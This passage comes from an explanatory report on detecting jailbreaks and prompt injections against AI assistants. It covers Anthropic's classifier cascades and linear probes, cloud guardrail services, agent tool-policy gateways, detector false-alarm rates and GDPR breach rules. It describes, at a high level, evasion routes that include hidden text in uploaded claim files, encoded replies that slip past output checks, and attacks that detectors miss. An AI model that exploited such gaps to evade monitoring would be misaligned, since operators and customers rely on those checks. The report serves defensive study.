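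At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only two could be due to chance. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the one that had previously checked answers, which may explain some of the improvement. But Anthropic made it by giving its existing input classifier the answer as well as the prompt, without special training for the new task, so the extra context probably explains much of the improvement.

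### Two stages instead of one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. Most of that money went to checking unsuspicious conversations about recipes, homework and spreadsheets.

Anthropic therefore added a first classifier that uses less compute. It scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to stop the answer. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags only trigger the second check. Anthropic set it to flag the great majority of known attacks, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

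This cascade, together with newer models and more efficient software, cut the exchange classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, 0.00878 per thousand queries. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, but it accounted for roughly 77% of the total because it had to process every exchange.

### The linear probe

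To make the first stage cheaper still, Anthropic stopped using a separate model for it. When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states, in each of its layers. Normally the system discards them once the model has produced its next token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up:

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

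In this formula, ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer because versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

A probe that scored each token separately would raise too many false alarms, since one odd word could stop a harmless answer. During training, Anthropic averaged the raw sums (written z, before σ converts them) over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

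z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens in a row each have a raw sum of −2 and the sixteenth jumps to 8. The last token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average across all sixteen is about −1.4, which gives about 20%. If all sixteen tokens have a raw sum of 2, the probability is 88%, so steady moderate evidence raises the probability more than a single spike does. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

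Training the probe is also difficult because people label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for those words. Anthropic's training method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. This lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless, while heavily penalizing a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Removing either this weighting or the averaging made the probe worse.

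Probes add very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

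On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the newer probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two detectors made different mistakes, and combining their scores caught more attacks than either did alone.

### Results of Constitutional Classifiers++

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the sum with the threshold. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The cost column covers only the detectors, with the older pair set at 100%.

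| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

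The clearest gain is that the final design uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests from real users. The company's first published system had refused 0.38%. But when Anthropic rebuilt that older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073%, so most of the reduction did not come from the exchange classifier or the probe. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

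Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a method that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours and produced answers to more than five questions. It would count as universal under a looser definition that requires answers to only a majority of the questions. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort, and they might also find them in its successor.

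Anthropic trained and red-teamed these classifiers for CBRN content only, so none of the insurer's four events would trigger them.

### Other detectors inside the model

Google has taken a similar approach to cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts to Gemini models for requests to help with hacking. Such requests closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems, and also resemble ordinary programming questions.

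Long prompts were the most difficult to check. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss one harmful paragraph in a hundred pages, because the harmless text dilutes the score. The Google team mainly addressed this by using the highest score anywhere in the prompt, or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training on long prompts would have given similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

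Google's cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much to run. Google has deployed such probes. However, attackers adapt to defences, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks tailored to them.

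Other detectors in this family compare a new prompt with stored examples. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, examine several, including three with quite different methods:

- MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer it checks how many malicious examples are mixed in among the new prompt's nearest harmless ones, and it looks for unusual changes from layer to layer.
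- GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the model's internal weights would alter its output. It compares the gradients for a new prompt with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those associated with phrases of refusal. It looks for signs that the model was close to refusing, even if it then complied.

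The examples such a detector stores affect which attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues found that replacing some of the stored prompts could improve detection of one family of attacks and worsen detection of another. A company that updates its examples after an incident may therefore become worse at detecting other attacks.

Combining information about the prompt and the answer helps here too. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in many positions at once. These models have hidden states for the answer before they produce any of its words. On one such model, LLaDA-8B, an average of 11.27% of attacks succeeded against a detector that used only the prompt's hidden states. Adding the blank answer's hidden states reduced the average to 3.31%. On another model, Dream-7B, 87% of attempts using one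 attack still succeeded against the same design.

All these methods require access to the model's internal computations. Providers have that access, as do companies that run open models on their own machines. A deployer that uses a model through a provider's service usually does not, so it has to look for manipulation in the messages, documents, answers and tool requests that pass through its own application.

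### Guardrail services from the cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell ready-made detectors to deployers. Their documentation explains what the detectors check but gives little detail about the models they use.

AWS and Microsoft sort attacks differently. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* follows the narrow definition of a jailbreak. Its example of a prompt injection is a bank customer who tells the assistant that it is now a chef and asks how to bake a pizza. Another category covers attempts to extract the operator's instructions. Microsoft separates attacks by source. Its Prompt Shields service has one detector for attacks in the user's messages and another for indirect injections in documents. The document detector's categories include fraud and data theft, which makes it the most obvious of these tools for event B.

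A filter also has to distinguish the operator's instructions from the user's text, because the two can look alike. An operator's instructions often begin with a line like "You are a banking assistant", and an attack may begin with "You are a chemistry expert". To keep the filter from flagging the operator's instructions, AWS requires developers who use certain API calls to tag the user's text. Without the tags, the service does not filter those calls for prompt attacks. If the insurer tags only what the customer types, the filter will not check the uploaded file that contains the hidden text.

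According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Google's service inspects each prompt and answer separately and keeps no history, so it can miss a forbidden request that a user spreads over several harmless-looking messages. It also does not decode text in Base64 or similar encodings. Microsoft's documentation lists encoded text among the user attacks its service recognises. AWS argues that decoding every possible format would be slow and would flag innocent product codes, so its service lets the model interpret the encoded text and then checks the answer. That should work if the answer is in plain language, but a user may be able to evade the check by also asking for an encoded reply, much as attackers evaded Anthropic's output classifier.

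Microsoft also offers spotlighting, which tries to prevent injections instead of detecting them. It converts outside documents into Base64 before the model processes them, to signal that the model should trust them less than the user's or operator's words. The encoding makes documents longer and more expensive to process, and the model occasionally mentions it in its answers, which can confuse users. Spotlighting is off by default, and agents cannot yet use it.

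When a detector flags a message, the deployer can usually choose whether to block it or only record it. Google Cloud recommends recording first, to learn how often the filters would interrupt legitimate customers. This is useful only if the deployer also turns on Google's logging service, because Google's detector, Model Armor, otherwise discards everything it has analysed. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the deployer's application has to act on it. Detectors can also change without any action by the deployer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the company automatically updates the models behind its filters, so an investigator who resubmits an old message may get a different result.

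### Detectors for a deployer's own rules

A general attack filter does not contain company-specific rules, such as an insurer's refund policy, so the cloud services let deployers add some rules of their own. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists denied topics, defined by the deployer, and exact words to block, such as competitors' names. Another filter blocks or masks personal details such as dates of birth and social security numbers.

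These tools suit some rules better than others. A filter for insults in the assistant's answers could stop event A. But if the insurer made refunds a denied topic, the assistant might no longer be able to tell customers the refund policy. The filter for personal details can recognise a date of birth but not whose it is, and customers are entitled to their own details. In event B, the stolen claim would contain the same kinds of information as a legitimate answer.

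AWS also offers a check that compares an answer with a set of logical rules. The company presents it mainly as a way to find hallucinations. If the insurer could write its refund conditions as logical rules, the check might also catch an assistant that promised a refund outside them, whether through manipulation or ordinary error.

Some deployers may do better with a detector trained on their own conversations. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by talking to a simulated patient. Some students try to push the simulation into unsafe or off-task behaviour. The researchers used 158 conversations containing 2,302 student messages, and two people had labelled each message as a jailbreak attempt or not.

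The detector works in two layers. In the first, four small language models each predict how people would rate a message on one quality: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour or distraction from the task. These models were trained on messages that six people had rated. The second layer is a classifier that uses the four predicted ratings to estimate whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. A teacher reviewing a flagged message can therefore check which quality caused the flag, which is harder with a single unexplained score.

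The researchers tested the detector on 281 messages from 11 conversations held out of training. The best of the seven second-layer classifiers they tried caught 50 of 61 attempts (82%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of nearly 8%. Its precision was 0.75, meaning that three quarters of its flags were correct. This false-alarm rate may be tolerable if a teacher looks at the flags later, but it would be far too high for an insurer that blocked every flagged message.

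An insurer could adapt the design to check qualities such as whether a message concerns the customer's own policy or claims an authority the customer does not have, but it would need its own labelled conversations. The clinical detector evaluates only what the student writes, so it finds attempts but does not show which ones succeeded. It also counts as jailbreaks some behaviour that a bank or insurer might call merely rude or off-topic. A manipulator who stayed professional and relevant would probably be harder to detect.

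### Checks on what an agent does

Agents cause most of their damage through tools, and a deployer can check a tool request without working out what the user meant. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts every tool request sent through it and checks it against rules the deployer has written. Because the rules run outside the agent's code, hidden text that causes the model to request a payment cannot change a rule that forbids payments.

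AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets only a user named John use the refund tool, and only for amounts within a set limit. The gateway refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that allows it. The gateway also applies rules literally. The example's description allows refunds of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse John a refund of exactly $500.

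For a rule like "no refunds", this is much more dependable than a classifier. It uses no score or threshold, and the gateway stops a forbidden refund however the request was worded. But the gateway will not stop a permitted action taken for a bad reason. For example, if John is logged in when a malicious email makes his agent request a $400 refund for a stranger, the request satisfies the rule.

Rules based on earlier events in a session can close part of this gap. AWS's system can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total below a budget. For event C, the insurer could refuse to change payout details unless the customer had just passed a second identity check. A rule can also use a classifier's score, for example to refuse a transfer when a prompt-attack detector has given the conversation a high score. Since June 2026, AWS's content and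 attack filters have also been able to inspect what the agent sends to its tools and what the tools return, according to the company's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

Microsoft's guardrails have four checkpoints: the user's input, the request to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview, as are agent guardrails in general. Microsoft warns that an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. If the insurer sets up a check for hidden instructions on the model but leaves it out of the agent's guardrail, the agent runs without that check.

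Microsoft describes another of its tools, Task Adherence, as a check on whether an agent's planned action or tool call fits the goals and instructions the agent received. If an employee asks for a summary of a file and the agent then tries to make a payment, the mismatch is suspicious even if the employee has permission to make payments. Such a check is less useful when the assignment is vague. For example, sending a refund could plausibly fit an instruction to "deal with" a customer's complaint.

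Data-flow checks track whose information an answer contains. When a tool retrieves a piece of data, the software labels it with where it came from and who may receive it. In event B, the claim file would carry its owner's customer number, and the application would not send its contents to anyone logged in under a different number. This works even if the hidden text goes undetected. However, a model may combine several files into one paragraph, and software cannot easily trace each sentence to its source file. A cautious system attaches all the labels to the whole paragraph, which protects the data but also blocks some legitimate answers.

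Event D would pass all the checks on actions. The insurer wants the system to process application papers and record a risk score, and the hidden text changes only the number. A score of 62 looks no more suspicious than a score of 48, and no data goes to the wrong person. The insurer would have to find the hidden text in the papers, or run the applications again without that text and notice that the scores changed.

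## How often detectors are right on real traffic

Apart from fixed rules on tool requests, most of these detectors depend on a threshold. Lowering it raises both the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

A developer can set the threshold without having any attacks to test on. It collects harmless messages, runs the detector on them and sorts the scores. If it will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, it puts the threshold at the score that only 1% of the examples exceed:

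τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

Here s(x) is the score of message x, C is the collection of harmless messages, and α is the accepted FPR. Q₁₋α is the score that a share α of the collection exceeds. With 1,000 messages in the collection and an α of 1%, ten score above the threshold. This procedure, called calibration, works only if later messages resemble those in the collection.

### A high AUROC with almost no detections

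Researchers often rate a detector without choosing a threshold, usually by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

Suppose a company tests a detector on 100 harmless messages and 50 attacks. Every attack scores higher than 92 of the harmless messages and lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks good. But if the company sets the threshold to allow a 5% FPR, the detector flags the five highest-scoring harmless messages and misses every attack, because all the attacks score below the threshold.

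Tehabsim and colleagues found a case almost this bad. One family of published jailbreaks, SAA, adds a suffix to a harmful request to make the model comply. On Llama-3, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks, but it caught only 0.2% of them with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Two companies using the detector with slightly different thresholds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well it works.

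### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

The SAA result comes from a larger experiment in which Tehabsim and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and four detectors that use a model's internal computations (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe). The tests covered four open models and twelve families of jailbreaks. The researchers calibrated each detector on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured false alarms on prompts that real people had sent to chatbots.

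With a threshold set on 200 curated harmless prompts from Dolly to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real ones, depending on the model. Sampling error from using only 200 prompts would rarely have pushed the rate above about 9%, and equally small samples of real prompts produced better thresholds. The Dolly threshold was too low because the curated prompts had lower scores than real ones. On a second collection of real prompts, the Dolly thresholds led to more than 5% being flagged in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

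Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but greatly reduced detections. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57%. The 96.5% rate had depended on a threshold that flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

Even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. At a 1% rate, the highest average detection by any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study on that same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

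Averages also overstate how well a detector protects against attacks, because an attacker can use whichever attack family it misses. The probe that averaged 41.6% caught no SAA attacks. The perplexity filter caught all of them on three of the four models, so the two would work well together, although each would add its own false alarms.

Changing a detector's stored examples to catch one type of attack can make it much worse at catching others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with SAA-style ones. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell.

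These results may not carry over to the best current systems. The four models are small and several generations old, and the researchers had to adapt some of the detectors to run on them. But the attackers were easy to defend against, because they used published prompts and never adjusted them to the detector. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% flag rate shows that a provider can keep false alarms far below 1%, at least for a narrow range of weapons-related content, but it does not measure how many attacks got through.

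### Independent tests of guardrails

Deployers usually buy or download a detector, so tests of those products are more relevant to them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor. Some of the systems were specialised detectors, and others were general language models that the researchers asked whether a prompt was harmful.

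Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, the highest rate in the study. It also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests that the researchers had disguised in the same ways, such as with role-play or encoded text. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the disguised harmless requests, but it took about six times as long per prompt. Seventeen of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attacks that rendered a prompt as a picture made of text characters.

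Whether all those flags are mistakes depends on what a company wants to know. Waibl and colleagues count a flag as false when someone wraps a harmless question in a jailbreak template, because the person has not asked for anything forbidden. A security team might still want to know that a user is trying out templates. Lakera's 81.9% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary customers. It flagged 20.3% of plain harmless prompts, while most of the other specialised filters flagged fewer than 1%.

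PIGuard, a detector that companies can run themselves, best balanced catching prompt injections with avoiding false alarms. It caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harm rather than injected instructions.

PIGuard's false-alarm rate did not stay low when the material changed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures false alarms on text that tools return to an agent, such as search results and account records. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar weakness with harmless prompts that discuss security or AI. The table shows how much the false-alarm rate can vary for two detectors.

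| Detector | Harmless material | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Web pages | 0.5% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| ProtectAI v2 | Prompts about security and AI | 21.6% | Shire and Kim |
| ProtectAI v2 | Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 30.1% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| ProtectAI v2 | Tool outputs in τ-bench, another agent test | 66.9% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
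| PIGuard | Prompts from two injection test sets | 0.3% | Waibl and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 29.5% | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| PIGuard | Requests in jailbreak disguises | 58.5% | Waibl and colleagues |

Because an agent makes many tool calls, one false alarm can stop a whole task. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The outputs it flagged contained no instructions, and a typical one was a routine password confirmation. An insurer should also test detectors on its own letters and policies, since one simple detector that Shire and Kim trained flagged 25% of harmless legal texts and none of the medical ones.

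Some detectors rarely flag tool outputs but also miss many attacks. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless direct prompts, then used the same thresholds on emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. When the instruction changed the model's task without mentioning anything harmful, for example by telling it to answer in another language, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%.

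The missed attacks had scores close to zero, so a company could not catch them by having staff review borderline cases. The scores were low partly because ordinary text surrounded the instructions. In one test, ProtectAI v2 gave instructions an average score of 0.600 when they were surrounded by meaningless filler and 0.007 when they were surrounded by a coherent document of the same length. The hidden text in event B would also be surrounded by ordinary text, in a claim letter.

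Biswas ran the injections on two small open models to check whether the detectors missed only weak attacks, which might still leave them useful. About two in five injections worked, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught. Of the injections that succeeded, between 53% and 68% had got past the two better detectors.

Developers' own tests can hide these problems because the test examples often come from the same collections as the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a probe on 18 collections of prompts. Its AUROC was 0.996 on new examples from collections used in training and 0.912 on other collections. A second classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector can score well partly by recognising a collection's format. Fomin also found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% of indirect injections and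 Llama Guard, a general safety filter, caught 27%. He works for a security company, Zenity, and was comparing these products with his own method, but his figures agree with Biswas's.

Newer detectors may be much better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that three larger detectors caught between 96% and 99% of injections at a 1% FPR. The test used 150 harmless prompts and 150 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break each other's defences. With so few harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on just one or two of them, and even a detector with no false alarms could have a true FPR of up to 2.4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance rather than adapted to the detectors. These detectors should be tested on emails and tool outputs before anyone relies on the figures.

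### Ten thousand alerts and forty attacks

Harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose an assistant handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them are attacks, and the detector catches 40% of the attacks. The table shows the results for two false-positive rates.

| | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 40 | 40 |
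| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | 500 |
| Total alerts | 10,039 | 540 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| Attacks missed | 60 | 60 |

If a person takes two minutes to check each alert, the first detector creates about 335 hours of work a day and the second creates about 18. For half the alerts to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.004%. The comparison also favors the second detector, because raising a threshold to reduce false alarms normally lets more attacks through.

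The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, about 29% of the alerts at a 1% FPR would be real. A company can't easily work out its own share from the number of alerts, because a small difference in the FPR changes that number so much. If the true FPR were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be about 1,000 extra alerts a day, 25 times the number of attacks the detector would catch at 100 attacks a day.

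Finding missed attacks is even harder. At a 1% FPR, the 60 missed attacks are spread among about 990,000 unflagged exchanges, so a reviewer reading a random sample would find an average of one per 16,500 exchanges. A company can instead send known attacks through its own system and count how many the detector flags. This takes little effort, but it only measures how well the detector catches attacks the company already knows about.

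Reviewing alerts by account instead of by message should make it easier to tell real attacks from false alarms, because attackers often try many versions of a prompt. Ten alerts from one account in an hour are more suspicious than ten from different customers. But false alarms also cluster by account, since a customer who works in computer security, or whose claim involves a poisoning, might trigger the same detector every day.

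### Attempts that worked and outputs that could do harm

Most of these tests count attempts, but an attempt that the model refuses may need no response. A detector that ignored refused attempts would still be useful if it caught the successful attacks. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, which uses decoys such as fake tools that an agent has no legitimate reason to use. It raised an alarm on only 25.8% to 36.5% of attack attempts, depending on the model, but on commercial models it caught 90.7% to 100% of the attacks that the agent obeyed.

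It also raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs. That is encouraging, but there were too few runs to establish a very low rate, since a true false positive rate of 0.6% could produce the same result. An attacker who knew about the decoys could try to avoid them. In event D, the system only records a score, so it would probably never touch a decoy.

A jailbreak that bypasses a model's safeguards may still produce harmless output. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the output is harmful. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes such a judge. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them to cause harm. The gap is large, although the sample was small and the stricter test was their own.

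*JailMeter* (2026) finds the same tendency on a different set of answers. Only 52.7% of the answers that HarmBench's method marked as jailbroken really were, and it missed about a fifth of the true jailbreaks. Other judges err in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes how FAR.AI ranks models, compares an automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. The labellers were experts in red-teaming but not in biology or chemistry, so some of their labels may be wrong.

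A company that sorts its incidents with an automated judge could therefore overstate or understate its problem severalfold, depending on the judge it chose. These judges also check for dangerous content, so none of them could detect that the insurer's ordinary-looking claim summary had gone to the wrong customer.

### What an alert can establish

An alert on a message establishes only that its score exceeded a threshold. It does not show that the sender meant harm, that the model complied, or that anything left the conversation. To establish a bypass, an investigator needs the model's answer and the rule it broke. Establishing a manipulated output also requires showing that the suspect text changed the answer. The absence of an alert proves even less, because these detectors miss many injections in documents.

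For the misuse view, this supports blocking a suspicious message but not punishing its sender. In the 1% FPR example, a company that closed an account after a single alert would be wrong more than 99 times out of 100. The misuse view also relies on event counts to follow trends, but the count may rise because the vendor updated its detector or because customers began asking about a new subject.

Detector errors matter least for the security view, because the decisive evidence comes from other records. In event B, the company can compare customer numbers to determine whether the claim reached the wrong person, whatever score the detector gave the uploaded document. In event C, the evidence is a changed account record. An alert is a useful lead in these cases, and a missed alert does less damage if the company also checks who received which data.

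Supporters of the harm view can largely ignore detector scores when the harm is visible. Event D is harder for them because it is unlikely to produce complaints and involves the kind of hidden text that detectors tend to miss. The insurer would do better to compare risk scores with those of similar applicants, or have staff reassess a random sample, than to wait for an alert.

These results weaken the near-miss view most. If companies had to report every alert, the recipient would get mostly false alarms. If they had to report every bypass, the totals would depend on how well each company detected them, so the company with the best detection would appear to have the worst problem. The results therefore favour the narrower scheme for reproduced flaws, perhaps extended to logged actions that no legitimate task explains.

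## Manipulated outputs under EU data protection and cybersecurity law

Under EU law, a manipulated output must be reported only if it compromised data or a service that a particular law protects. A detector's alert does not trigger this duty. Four laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the NIS2 Directive covers important services such as energy and hospitals, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of digital products. The AI Act's own reporting duty applies alongside these.

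All four laws use the security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leaked file is fairly easy to classify, but a manipulated output is harder because the company may have lost nothing and its stored records may be unchanged.

### The three parts of a personal data breach

The text of the GDPR, available from Poland's data protection authority UODO, defines a personal data breach in Article 4. An event has to meet three conditions:

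1. There is a breach of security.
2. It leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access.
3. The data are personal, meaning that they relate to an identified or identifiable person.

The result may be accidental or unlawful, so a company does not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate its assistant, or even that there was an attacker. This removes most of the difficulty of telling a jailbreak from an ordinary error.

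The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, sorts breaches by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The board considers losses of confidentiality and integrity "relatively clear" and losses of availability less obvious. With language models, loss of integrity is probably the least clear of the three.

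### Does permitted access rule out a breach?

Suppose hidden text makes an assistant show one customer another customer's file. The assistant had permission to open every file, the customer had logged in properly, and nobody broke through an access control. The company could argue that its security worked because its systems enforced the permissions it had set, and that its mistake was to give the assistant too many. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, but a company does not have to report a failure to take them unless a breach follows. The definition of a personal data breach gives this argument some support, because its first condition, a breach of security, would be redundant if every unauthorised disclosure automatically met it.

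The opposing argument is that the disclosure was unauthorised because of who received the data. The EDPB considers a disclosure unauthorised when the recipient has no authority to receive the data, and the assistant's permissions do not give the customer that authority. The board adds that security incidents can arise from a company's own processing as well as from an outside attack. In an example very close to the assistant's case, the annex to its guidelines describes a hosting company that finds an error in its user authorisation code. The error lets any user open any other user's account, although the software, like the assistant, was running as written. The board advises that there may be no breach to notify if nobody used the flaw.

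On this reading, the first condition still excludes some unlawful disclosures, such as a company deliberately selling its customer list without a legal basis, because the company's security has not failed. The assistant's case is different because the company had meant to keep the files apart, and the manipulation defeated that separation.

The argument from the recipient is stronger, and companies should plan for authorities to accept it. In *AI in Business Operations*, the law firm E+H proposes a practical test of whether the user could have opened the same content in the system it came from. If not, the assistant has disclosed it without authority.

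The test works less well for employees. Suppose a claims handler who can open every file jailbreaks an internal assistant into summarising one. The assistant has shown her nothing she couldn't have seen with her own login. But if she was looking up a neighbour, she had no business reason to see the file, and the company may have a breach whether or not she used the assistant.

If the model retrieved the wrong file and an output guardrail blocked the answer, no unauthorised person saw the file unless the agent had already emailed it to an outside address. A company should check the tool requests for this before concluding that the file was not disclosed.

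### When a changed output alters personal data

If someone manipulates an assistant into changing a customer's bank details, the assistant has altered personal data. This clearly fits the EDPB's description of an integrity breach as an unauthorised or accidental alteration of personal data.

Other manipulated outputs do not change the stored records. For example, a customer might get the assistant to tell him that his deductible is zero while his policy record still shows €500. The answer is false information about him, but only he has it and he knows how he got it, so it would be odd to treat this as a breach of his personal data.

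The difficult case is an output that becomes a record, such as an applicant's risk score calculated from papers that contain hidden text. If the score replaces an earlier one, the system has altered existing data. If it is the applicant's first score, two readings are plausible.

On the narrow reading, the manipulation altered nothing, because no score existed before it. The false score violates the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, but it is not a breach of security. On the broad reading, the definition protects data while a system processes them as well as data in storage. The applicant's details were correct when they were entered, and the hidden text distorted the score the system produced from them.

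Under the narrow reading, an attacker who changes a score one second after the system saves it causes a breach, but one who changes it a second earlier does not, even though the underwriter relies on the same wrong number. This awkward result favours the broad reading for outputs that a company stores or acts on. Without that limit, the broad reading would also cover the customer with the zero deductible. However, the GDPR does not mention reliance, and the EDPB's guidelines contain no example involving a language model. A company that adopts the narrow reading should at least record the event and why it chose that reading.

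### Invented personal data

A jailbroken assistant may also make things up. If a user asks for Maria Keller's claim, it may produce a diagnosis and a payment that are not in any file. If Maria Keller does not exist, there is usually no personal data and so no breach.

If she is a real customer, the invented diagnosis is very likely personal data. The definition covers any information relating to her, and the accuracy principle would be pointless if the definition excluded false statements. It is less certain whether inventing the diagnosis is a breach. A false report of an illness can damage someone's reputation as badly as a true one, and the EDPB lists damage to reputation among the possible effects of a breach. But the second condition covers destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure and access. It does not include creation, and nobody has received anything the company held.

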